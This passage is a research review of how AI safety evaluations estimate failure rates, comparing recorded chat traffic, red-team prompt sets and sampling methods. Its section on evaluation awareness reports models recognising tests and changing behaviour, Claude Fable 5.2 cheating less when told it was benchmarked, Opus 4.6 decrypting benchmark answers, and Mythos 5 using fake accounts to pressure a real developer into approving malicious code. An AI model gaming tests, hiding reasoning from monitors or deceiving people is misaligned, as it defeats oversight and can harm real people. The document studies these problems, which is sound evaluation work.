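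WildChat did worst on six kinds of failure that Sheahan and Carroll considered most relevant to AI agents, including lying about tools, calculator hacking and claiming to have finished work. They report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This seems inconsistent with another figure in their post, an average error of 3.6-fold for eight categories that include these six. The smallest possible error on that scale is onefold, so errors in the six categories cannot be 37 times as large as in the others. Sheahan and Carroll describe the 37-fold figure as comparing "raw" errors, so it may lack the adjustment that stops a category with very few cases from producing an enormous ratio. Errors in the six categories were also significantly larger on a second measure, which allows for small counts. The forecasts for these categories are clearly worse, but the 37-fold figure is probably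 a poor estimate of the difference.

This weakness is to be expected, because most WildChat conversations are short and so give a model few chances to misreport the result of a long task. In the sample, 3% of conversations contained only a greeting.

Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's judge reads to detect deception. Hiding the reasoning from the judge raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold in the post, and from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold in the paper, where the difference was not statistically significant. Accuracy fell most for concealed uncertainty, probably because a model's confident wrong answer looks the same whether or not its reasoning expressed doubt.

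All these error figures are for OpenAI's models, and WildChat consists of conversations with earlier OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues say they don't know whether WildChat would predict the behaviour of other companies' models equally well. Those companies could find out by running the same comparison on their own traffic.

### The agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with each model replying to 10,000 prompts. They had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without a fixed list of failures, because the companies have different rules about what is allowed.

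The resulting ranking closely matched one based on Petri, an Anthropic tool that is very different from WildChat. Petri generates artificial conversations over many turns to draw out serious misbehaviour, such as deceiving people or undermining human oversight. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and the rank correlation was 0.973, where 1 would mean an identical order. Of the 55 pairs of models, 53 were in the same order. Both figures fit only if one model was two places higher or lower in the second ranking and the two models it passed each moved by one place.

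Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is right. Tests on ordinary conversations may measure a general tendency to behave well that carries over to serious situations. If so, cheap tests on recorded data would give some information about dangers that almost never occur in that data. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend heavily on everyday faults, such as making things up or following instructions poorly, even though its scenarios are about more serious matters. WildChat and Petri would then agree because both measure general quality, and neither ranking would reveal much about rare, serious misbehaviour.

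Release dates may also explain some of the agreement. Newer models tend to do better in both sets of results, and any two measures that improve over time will rank old and new models in much the same order. Sheahan and Carroll even used release dates to match some unlabelled points on the Petri chart to models. A stricter test would compare models released at about the same time, using only Petri's most serious scenarios. If WildChat still predicted the order, the first explanation would be much more convincing.

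The agreement does not seem to depend much on the choice of judge. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI model may be lenient towards other OpenAI models, with which it shares policies and training methods. When they repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge, only five of the 105 pairs changed order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias. The close match with Petri's ranking is better evidence against a large bias, because that ranking came from another company. A judge from a third company would have been a simple way to check.

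Even if the rankings matched perfectly, a Petri score could not be converted into a failure rate, because nobody knows how often users create situations like those in its invented scenarios.

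## Whether the model can tell a test from a real user

Petri's conversations are invented, and a model may notice that. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it. Researchers use the term for three different things. A model may be able to identify a test when asked. It may write in its reasoning, without being asked, that it is probably in a test. Or it may act differently because it has recognised the test, and only this third case makes the test misleading about the model's behaviour in use.

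A model can tell a test from a real user only by the text, files and tool results it receives, so it could not identify a test in which the evaluator sent exactly what a real user would send. Evaluation awareness therefore matters when test inputs look unlike the inputs they stand for. Recorded conversations have an advantage because they contain real users' typing errors, digressions and half-explained requests. A prompt writer has to invent such details, and a short HarmBench request has little room for them.

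The problem is smaller if real attackers send the same text as evaluators. Someone who pastes an AdvBench request into ChatGPT gives the model the same input as an evaluator who does so. Even if the model treats both as tests, the evaluator has correctly measured how it responds to that kind of attacker.

A model may also recognise a published test by its contents. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers, according to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp* (2026). Doing so inflates a score for ability, not safety, but a model could recognise a well-known harmful request in the same way.

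### GPT-5.2 in tests and in ordinary use

Needham, Edkins and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that models, when asked, could often identify the tests among transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

Williams and colleagues applied the same idea to GPT-5.2 in their study of deployment simulation, in which a model writes new replies to recorded conversations. They compared real ChatGPT conversations, simulated ones and several existing tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each full transcript and judged whether it came from a test. One monitoring program searched the model's reasoning for explicit statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Another searched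 for "metagaming", or reasoning about the oversight process itself, a measure from *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026).

| GPT-5.2 | Existing tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript labelled a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
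| Reasoning about oversight | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

In simulated conversations, all three rates were within 2.6 times those in real ones.

GPT-5.2 could evidently identify far more tests than it remarked on, partly because the copy sorting the transcripts had an easier job. It was asked directly whether each one was a test, and it could read the whole transcript, including the reply. Its reasoning suggests that it relied mostly on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments. A maths problem looks like a test whoever sends it, and recognising it as one probably has little effect on the answer. The monitor found no statements about alignment testing in the tests of ability.

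The alignment tests are more worrying. Reasoning about oversight appeared in 62% to 76% of their transcripts, and the monitors judged that it affected the model's decisions more there than in simulated conversations. But these tests put the model in unusual situations, such as a coding task that is impossible to complete honestly, and a real user who created the same situation might arouse the same suspicion. Most of ChatGPT's traffic is nothing like that, so comparing the tests with all of it can't show how much of the suspicion came from the tests being artificial.

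Two groups of the tests checked for scheming (secretly pursuing goals of the model's own) and for reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task). The others measured ability in coding, mathematics and answering questions. None was a set of harmful requests, so the 98.9% does not apply to HarmBench or AdvBench. Their bare requests have few of the format cues that made the other tests recognizable, and ToxicChat shows that real users also send undisguised harmful messages. But a model may have seen the published requests in training and so recognize them. An evaluator could check whether a model can tell the difference by mixing HarmBench requests with harmful ones from WildChat and asking the model to sort them.

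The good result for simulation came from GPT-5.2 continuing its own conversations, but a new model has to continue an older model's and might notice that the earlier replies are not in its own style. Another part of the study suggests that this is a minor problem. When GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, it said in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies that it was being evaluated, compared with 2.2 in real use. Both rates are based on very few cases.

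### Newer models and unstated awareness

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, says that in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. It also says that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

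The 96% is far above GPT-5.2's highest rate of 26.80%, but the two rates are hard to compare because the models and tests differ. Considering that something might be a test is also a weaker condition than stating that it is one, since a careful model might raise the possibility in every run and then ignore it.

Evaluation awareness has also risen in Chinese models, from almost none to nearly the American level within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026). The research came from a laboratory called Neo Research. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models.

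A model's written output is also becoming a less reliable guide to what it has recognised. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing out any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a given subject out of their reasoning when told to, though AISI did not measure how often they do so without instructions. A model that can do this much work without writing it out could surely identify a test without mentioning it, so a low rate of stated awareness is weaker evidence than it used to be that a model does not recognise tests.

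Anthropic tries to get around this by examining the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the method and results from the Mythos 5.2 system card. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

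That comes closer to measuring an effect on behaviour, but cheema reasonably complains that the card gives little idea of the effect's size or direction. A judge who sees a connection between a model's internal state and its choice has not shown that the model would have chosen differently without that state. Finding out requires changing the model's awareness of being tested and seeing whether its choice changes.

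### Which way the score moves

Suppose a model acts on a suspicion of being tested in a share *s* of test runs and a share *u* of comparable real situations. If it fails at rate *f*ₛ when it does so and *f*ₙ otherwise, then

rate in the test − rate in use = (*s* − *u*)(*f*ₛ − *f*ₙ)

The error disappears if the model is equally suspicious in both settings, or if suspicion doesn't change what it does. If suspicion makes the model behave better, the test makes it look safer than it is. The rates at which GPT-5.2 could label transcripts aren't estimates of *s* and *u*, because they measure only what it can recognise when asked.

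*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that suggests how large the effect could be, using a task built to tempt models into cheating. Adding a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with more safeguards.

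If Fable 5.2 acted on suspicion in 96% of test runs and never in real use, the formula gives a measured cheating rate of about 8% when the real rate was 34%. This is probably an extreme case, since AISI's 96% counts every run in which the model considered the possibility that it was being tested, whether or not it acted on it. But the 34% may be too low, because the model could have suspected a test in some runs even without the added line. The experiment covers one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

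An earlier experiment, described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, changed the model instead of the prompt. Anthropic identified patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had grown stronger during alignment training, several of them associated with fake or suspicious content. Suppressing some of these patterns made the model mention tests much less and misbehave more. This would be expected if awareness of being tested had been improving its behaviour, but the suppression may also have damaged something else that kept the model well behaved.

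OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide how to respond. All six models made the right decision less often in safety tests than in comparable real work, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose.

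That gap alone could have an ordinary explanation, such as harder decisions in the tests. The researchers' experiment is more informative. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its success rate in one direction and naming a wrong objective changed it in the other, both substantially. This may also explain peralice's result, because the added line told Fable 5.2 both that it was being tested and that the test was about its behaviour.

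A model can also behave worse when it believes that nothing is real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that during an AISI security test in July 2026, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reconstructed the episode in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test.

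Mythos 5's stated belief that it was in a test may have been more of an excuse for attacking than a cause, because it also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. That seems right, particularly since the people in this case were real.

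The direction of the error thus seems to depend on the purpose the model infers for the test. A set of plainly harmful requests has an obvious purpose, and the expected answer is a refusal. Awareness of the test, if it has any effect, probably lowers the failure rate and makes the model look safer than it is. In a test for needless refusals, awareness could make the model look more helpful than it is. In a long agent task with an unclear purpose, it could push the score either way. The prediction about harmful requests is only an inference, because these experiments tested agents and misalignment, not refusals.

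Comparisons between models are also less reliable because models differ in how aware they are of being tested. XenoSpectrum reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 after the July incident, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to improved training or greater awareness of being tested. Either could lower the failure rate on the same test.

### What recorded conversations can and cannot fix

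For chatbots, recorded conversations are the most convincing remedy so far, because GPT-5.2's simulated rates were so close to the real ones. But logs go out of date, and a change in privacy rules can alter which conversations a company may reuse.

A conversation's age may also make it recognisable as a test. A 2026 model continuing a WildChat exchange from 2023 could detect outdated references, or earlier replies in the style of a much weaker model. Williams and colleagues measured test awareness on ChatGPT traffic from GPT-5.2's own release, so their result doesn't show that WildChat is equally hard to recognise.

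Conversations that involve tools are harder to replay realistically. An agent may open files and run commands that nobody ran in the original conversation, and if a simulated file contradicts what the model read earlier, the model has reason to suspect a test. OpenAI's tool simulator has access to the original task, so it can reproduce the outages and connection failures from that task. Williams and colleagues consider this important because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. The original task is less helpful when the new model works very differently, as a more capable model might.

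GPT-5.4, acting as the judge, could barely tell the best simulated endings from real ones, but the simulated work came from a newer model, GPT-5.5. A newer model may notice flaws that an older one misses, so developers would have to repeat this check with each release, preferably using the new model as the judge.

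## Using recorded traffic and deliberate attacks together

Replaying recorded conversations makes a test harder for a model to recognise, but a replay contains only what users have already sent. Red-teamers can try prompts that nobody has sent yet, but they cannot tell how often users will send them. Most evaluators therefore need both kinds of data, and which one to use depends on the question they are trying to answer.

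### Which data answers which question

| Question | Data that can answer it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the model fail in use? | A random or weighted sample of deployment traffic | Quoting the failure rate on an adversarial set |
| Can it fail in this way at all? | Red teaming, with one confirmed example | Treating an unsuccessful search as proof that it can't |
| Did a fix work? | The old failures, new attacks of the same kind, and ordinary traffic | Rerunning only the prompts that led to the fix |
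| Which model is safer against a given attacker? | The same harmful goals for each model, with attacks adapted to each on the same budget | Reusing attacks written to beat one of the models |

After a fix, the model may have learnt to refuse only the exact prompts its developers trained on, which new attacks of the same kind would reveal. It may also have started refusing harmless requests, and only ordinary traffic shows how many users that affects. The developers should also rerun the old failures on the old model, because some may pass on a second try even without the fix (regression to the mean).

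Comparing two models takes far more prompts than most adversarial sets contain. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is 22.6%. A set can therefore be large enough to show that one model's failure rate is probably below 1%, yet much too small to show which of two models fails less often. Sending both models the same prompts reduces the number needed if they tend to fail on the same ones.

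### Sampling risky conversations more heavily

A random sample of traffic wastes most of its effort when failures are rare. In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the traffic into groups, samples each group at its own rate, and weights each group's failure rate by its share of the traffic. This is the earlier traffic-share formula, with both the shares and the failure rates measured on real conversations. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from the truth, is

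SE = √[Σ *w*ₖ² *f*ₖ(1 − *f*ₖ) / *n*ₖ]

where *w*ₖ is the group's share of traffic, *f*ₖ its failure rate and *n*ₖ the number of conversations sampled from it.

Suppose that a classifier that takes little compute to run flags 1% of conversations as risky. The model fails on 0.9% of those and on 0.001% of the rest, so its overall failure rate is about 0.01%. The evaluator has time to examine 10,000 conversations. A random sample of that size from all traffic would contain one failure on average, and the standard error of the estimated failure rate would be 0.010 percentage points, as large as the rate itself. The table shows what happens if the evaluator samples 5,000 flagged and 5,000 unflagged conversations instead.

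| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 1% | 99% |
| Failure rate | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| Conversations sampled | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Failures expected in the sample | 45 | 0.05 |
| Share of the squared standard error | 8% | 92% |

The standard error falls to 0.0046 points. A purely random sample would need about 47,000 conversations to do as well.

Nearly all the remaining error comes from the unflagged group, although it contains only a tenth of the failures. About 95% of the time, the 5,000 unflagged conversations contain no failure, and the estimate comes out near 0.009%. If they contain one, it represents so much traffic that it adds 0.02 percentage points, roughly tripling the estimate. An evaluator who finds none and puts zero into the formula will get a standard error of only 0.0013 percentage points, which is far too small. The 3/*n* rule for clean results gives a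 more realistic limit, allowing the unflagged group to contribute up to about 0.06%.

Neyman's 1934 work on sampling also shows that the best split is proportional to *w*ₖ√[*f*ₖ(1 − *f*ₖ)]. Here that means about 2,300 flagged conversations and 7,700 unflagged ones, for a standard error of 0.0041 points. So even with a good classifier, the evaluator should sample mostly unflagged conversations. Oversampling flagged ones is still worthwhile if developers want failures to study, since the even split finds about 45 failures.

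Pinterest has used a more flexible version every day for over a year to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how it works. Instead of forming groups, the system gives each item *j* a sampling weight

*w*ⱼ = *C*ⱼ(*s*ⱼ + ε)

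where *C*ⱼ is the number of views, *s*ⱼ is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models, and ε is a small constant that gives even the safest-looking item some chance of selection. A language model labels the sampled items, and the calculation divides each one's contribution by its chance of selection. The risk score decides only which items to examine. A poor score therefore makes the estimate less precise without pushing it up or down.

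A wrong label on an item that had little chance of selection can badly distort the result. When the estimate jumps, Pinterest repeats the labelling and sends the violations that most affect the estimate to experts. The same precaution makes sense in the example above, where one false alarm among the unflagged conversations would shift the estimate as much as a real failure.

### Why invented prompts get no weight

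Reweighting works only if the evaluator knows how common each sampled item is in traffic. If input *x* occurs in traffic with probability *P*(*x*) and the evaluator samples it with probability *Q*(*x*), the evaluator should multiply the result for *x* by *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*). For a conversation from a stratified sample, this ratio is its group's share of traffic divided by its group's share of the sample. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a survey of security flaws in add-on packages for AI agents, packages containing scripts made up 40% of the sample but 11.5% of the population. Correcting for this difference gives each package with scripts a weight of about 0.29 and each package without scripts a weight of about 1.48.

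We don't know *P*(*x*), the probability of receiving a given prompt in deployment, for prompts that a red-teamer invented. Thousands of people might send such a prompt, or nobody might. No calculation can therefore convert the failure rate on these prompts into a failure rate in deployment, however many prompts are tested.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates its tests on inputs that models often get wrong, then corrects for having done so. This correction is possible because the researchers specify the distribution of inputs in advance, so they know every *P*(*x*). The resulting failure rate is for that distribution, which users' requests may or may not follow.

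An evaluator could instead weight a whole kind of attack by its share of traffic. If 0.1% of traffic is role-play requests for malware, and the model fails on 5% of invented requests of that kind, then such failures would make up an estimated 0.005% of traffic. This assumes that invented requests succeed as often as real ones, which is doubtful when red-teamers have kept the prompts that work best. The evaluator could check by testing the model on a sample of logged requests of the same kind.

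A safer approach is to use the red team's discoveries to decide which recorded traffic to sample. If red-teamers find that a model gives dangerous advice when a request is presented as a translation exercise, the developer can build a classifier for such requests and sample them heavily as a separate group. This makes the estimate more precise without including the invented prompts in the calculation. Williams and colleagues suggest adding stratified sampling to deployment simulation for failures too rare for a random sample to catch.

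When an evaluator doesn't know how likely each item was to be selected, the only safe course is to analyze the samples separately. *RealCompanion* (2026), a test of how well models understand people from long records of real conversations, uses one set of messages drawn in proportion to the traffic and others selected because they seemed to require memory. It calculates every rate that describes the traffic from the proportional set alone. A rate calculated from all the messages together would not describe either the traffic or the selected messages.

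### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

Even a stratified sample may contain no examples of a very rare failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Erik Jones and colleagues, estimates the risk of such failures from prompts that come close to causing them. A prompt that a model refuses whenever an evaluator tries it may still have a small chance *p* of producing the harmful output. The method measures *p* for each prompt in a small test set, then uses the highest values to predict the highest *p* among many more prompts.

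It first converts each *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*). It then assumes that, among the highest scores, the share *S* of prompts scoring above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores. The score that one prompt in *n* exceeds is then −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*.

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a *p* of at least one in a million, and one prompt in 1,000 has a *p* of at least one in 10,000. Between these points −ln *p* falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the line stays straight, it falls by another third each time the prompts become ten times rarer. One prompt in 10,000 would then have a *p* of at least about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 at least about 1.7%. A test that sent 1,000 such prompts once each would almost certainly have found nothing.

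Jones and colleagues tested this on prompts that a language model wrote to get instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest *p* among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. They report that 86% of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

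The average error was much larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the forecasts that were off by more than a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average absolute error was below 0.02, so many of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities. In most of the tests, *p* was the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but excludes every other wording of the same instructions.

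The method assumes that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the line must also stay straight far beyond the test, and that the test must include the riskiest kinds of prompt. They tried the method on WildChat prompts marked as toxic, with *p* as the chance that the reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

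A small test can easily miss a rare and dangerous kind of prompt. In Schwarzer and Niekum's artificial task, computer-optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while the 891 later prompts usually contained at least one, so the forecast line from the test described only the milder prompts. Red-teamers can search for the missing kind directly, so their work is a useful check on such forecasts.

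A broad range of prompts matters even more because small changes in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to reply harmfully. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4, a small open model, had about a one-in-a-million chance of replying harmfully to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Among 25 rewordings that were not designed as attacks, the highest chance was 19%. They also forecast the worst case among unseen prompts fairly accurately, but they split their rewordings at random, so most requests would have had versions in both halves. This makes the forecast easier than one about new requests.

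Another method tests whether a fix made a known failure rarer. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained a small model to write code that checks a secret without leaking information through how long the check takes. When they ran the original and the retrained model 2,000 times each, they typically saw no failures from either, so they couldn't tell whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand runs to find out by counting failures.

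Their method instead reverses the training's effect on the model's token probabilities and exaggerates the reversal until failures become common. It measures the failure rate at that point and extrapolates back to the two real versions of the model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct count. The method needs the full token probabilities of both versions, which outsiders can get only for open models. Because it estimates the failure rate on chosen prompts, it can confirm that a fix worked on those prompts but can't measure how much the fix helps users.

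### Adversarial sets built from real conversations

Some adversarial sets, such as OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, start from real conversations. They keep much of a chat log's realism and may include harms that nobody had listed. They are probably harder for a model to recognise as tests than a bare HarmBench request is. However, the reassuring results for GPT-5.2 on this point came from randomly chosen conversations, not from selected failures.

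A test set selected from an old model's failures can still miss most of a new model's failures. Suppose the old model fails on 0.1% of conversations, and the new one fails on 20% of those and on 0.05% of the rest. The new model's overall failure rate is about 0.07%, and 71% of its failures are in conversations the old model handled well. The test set contains none of these. This may help explain why the Production Benchmarks did little better than chance at predicting the larger changes in use.

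The evaluator can fix this by keeping a random sample of the conversations that the old model passed and recording the sampling rate. The old model's verdict then serves the same purpose as the classifier in a stratified sample, and the evaluator can estimate a rate for all the conversations. The estimate is no longer valid if the evaluator edits the conversations, for example by adding a jailbreak to each. The edited versions may still look real, but nobody knows how often users would send them.

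### What a report should state

A reader can interpret a failure rate only if the report explains where the inputs came from and what the evaluator counted.

| Field | Sample of traffic | Adversarial prompt set |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Service, dates and excluded users | Who wrote the prompts, and from which list of harms |
| Selection rule | Sampling rate for each group | Which prompts the makers dropped, and why |
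| Model used for selection | Classifier that formed the groups | Any model that the prompts had to defeat |
| Unit counted | Replies, conversations or users | Replies, prompts, goals or whole campaigns |
| Judge error | Error rates in each group, including the unflagged one | Error rates for each model and attack |
| Population claimed | For example, one month's eligible conversations | Attackers with stated goals, access and number of tries |

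In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that the makers of every dataset answer a standard list of questions about it, including whether it is a sample from a larger set, how they drew the sample, and whether it is representative. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues note that makers of red-teaming sets rarely document such choices.

A datasheet can't describe a test that someone runs later, so Kaur proposes a separate template for each model and category of harm. The template records the exact numbers of trials and failures, the number of replies per prompt, how strongly the results of similar prompts are correlated, and how often the same procedure succeeds against a model known to have the weakness. Kaur's preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers found only one result with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

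Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 shows why it matters whether a rate is measured per prompt or per response. It reports that four of 328 prompts, or 1.2%, led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But the testers sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of such responses. The rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24%, if each of the four prompts produced just one, to close to 1.2%, if nearly all their responses were harmful. The rate per response matters more for deployment because users receive responses.

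An evaluation also needs a stated rule for counting uncertain verdicts. *Agent Skills in the Wild* found vulnerabilities in 26.1% of packages after leaving out those its classifier was unsure about. Counting them all as vulnerable would have raised the figure to 29.9%.

### Official guidance

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025) applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it accept that evaluation continues throughout a model's life and that they should keep checking whether their safeguards work.

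Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises an appendix that requires evaluators' methods for drawing out a model's abilities to match both the capabilities of people who might misuse the model and the context in which the developer expects people to use it. One set of prompts is unlikely to do both well. Because the requirement covers what attackers can do but not how often they do it, a company could meet it without estimating a failure rate in traffic. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) deals more directly with validity, collecting practices that may improve external validity, reproducibility and internal validity (whether the test supports conclusions about the test itself).

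The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has so far concentrated on benchmarks. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST sought comments on a draft guide until 31 March 2026 and acknowledged that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". In a separate report, NIST recommends statistical models that often measure the uncertainty in benchmark scores more precisely, and demonstrates them on 22 language models. More precise estimates of uncertainty are useful, but they don't show whether the benchmark questions resemble what users ask.

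NIST (2026) invited comments in August on another draft, which comes closer to basing the choice of data on the question being evaluated. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the draft gives organisations a four-stage method for building tests around their own objectives. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) from Singapore's AI safety institute explicitly leaves out red teaming and the interpretation of results, so evaluators who want to combine attacks with recorded traffic need other guidance.

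### Who can see the traffic

Reweighting to a deployment rate requires current traffic, which only the company running the service has. Even the company may not be able to use all of it. OpenAI's study left out users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, and no reweighting can correct for their absence.

Stratified sampling reduces the number of private conversations that need to be reviewed. In the example above, it achieved with 10,000 conversations what would otherwise take 47,000. But it would also direct reviewers towards conversations about sex, self-harm or crime, which users would least want a stranger to read. Removing personal details helps to protect users but, as OpenAI suspected with GPT-5.5, can mislead the judge.

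Outsiders can use WildChat for rough estimates, but these are too inaccurate to tell similar models apart. A company could give them better evidence without sharing users' conversations. An outside body could write the judge's instructions and set the sampling rates, and the company could run the test on its own traffic and return only the counts. The outsiders would still need a way to check that the company had followed the plan.

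Companies may also be unwilling to publish the counts. Dobi and colleagues explain Pinterest's method in detail and test it on simulated data, but the company keeps its actual rates for sensitive policies confidential. Dobi and colleagues say that regulators increasingly expect platforms to measure what users are exposed to, under laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act, and lawmakers could ask the same of chatbot companies. Public registration, which OpenAI used for its GPT-5.4 forecasts, lets outsiders see whether a company changed a forecast after learning the outcome, but they still have to trust the company's count of what happened.
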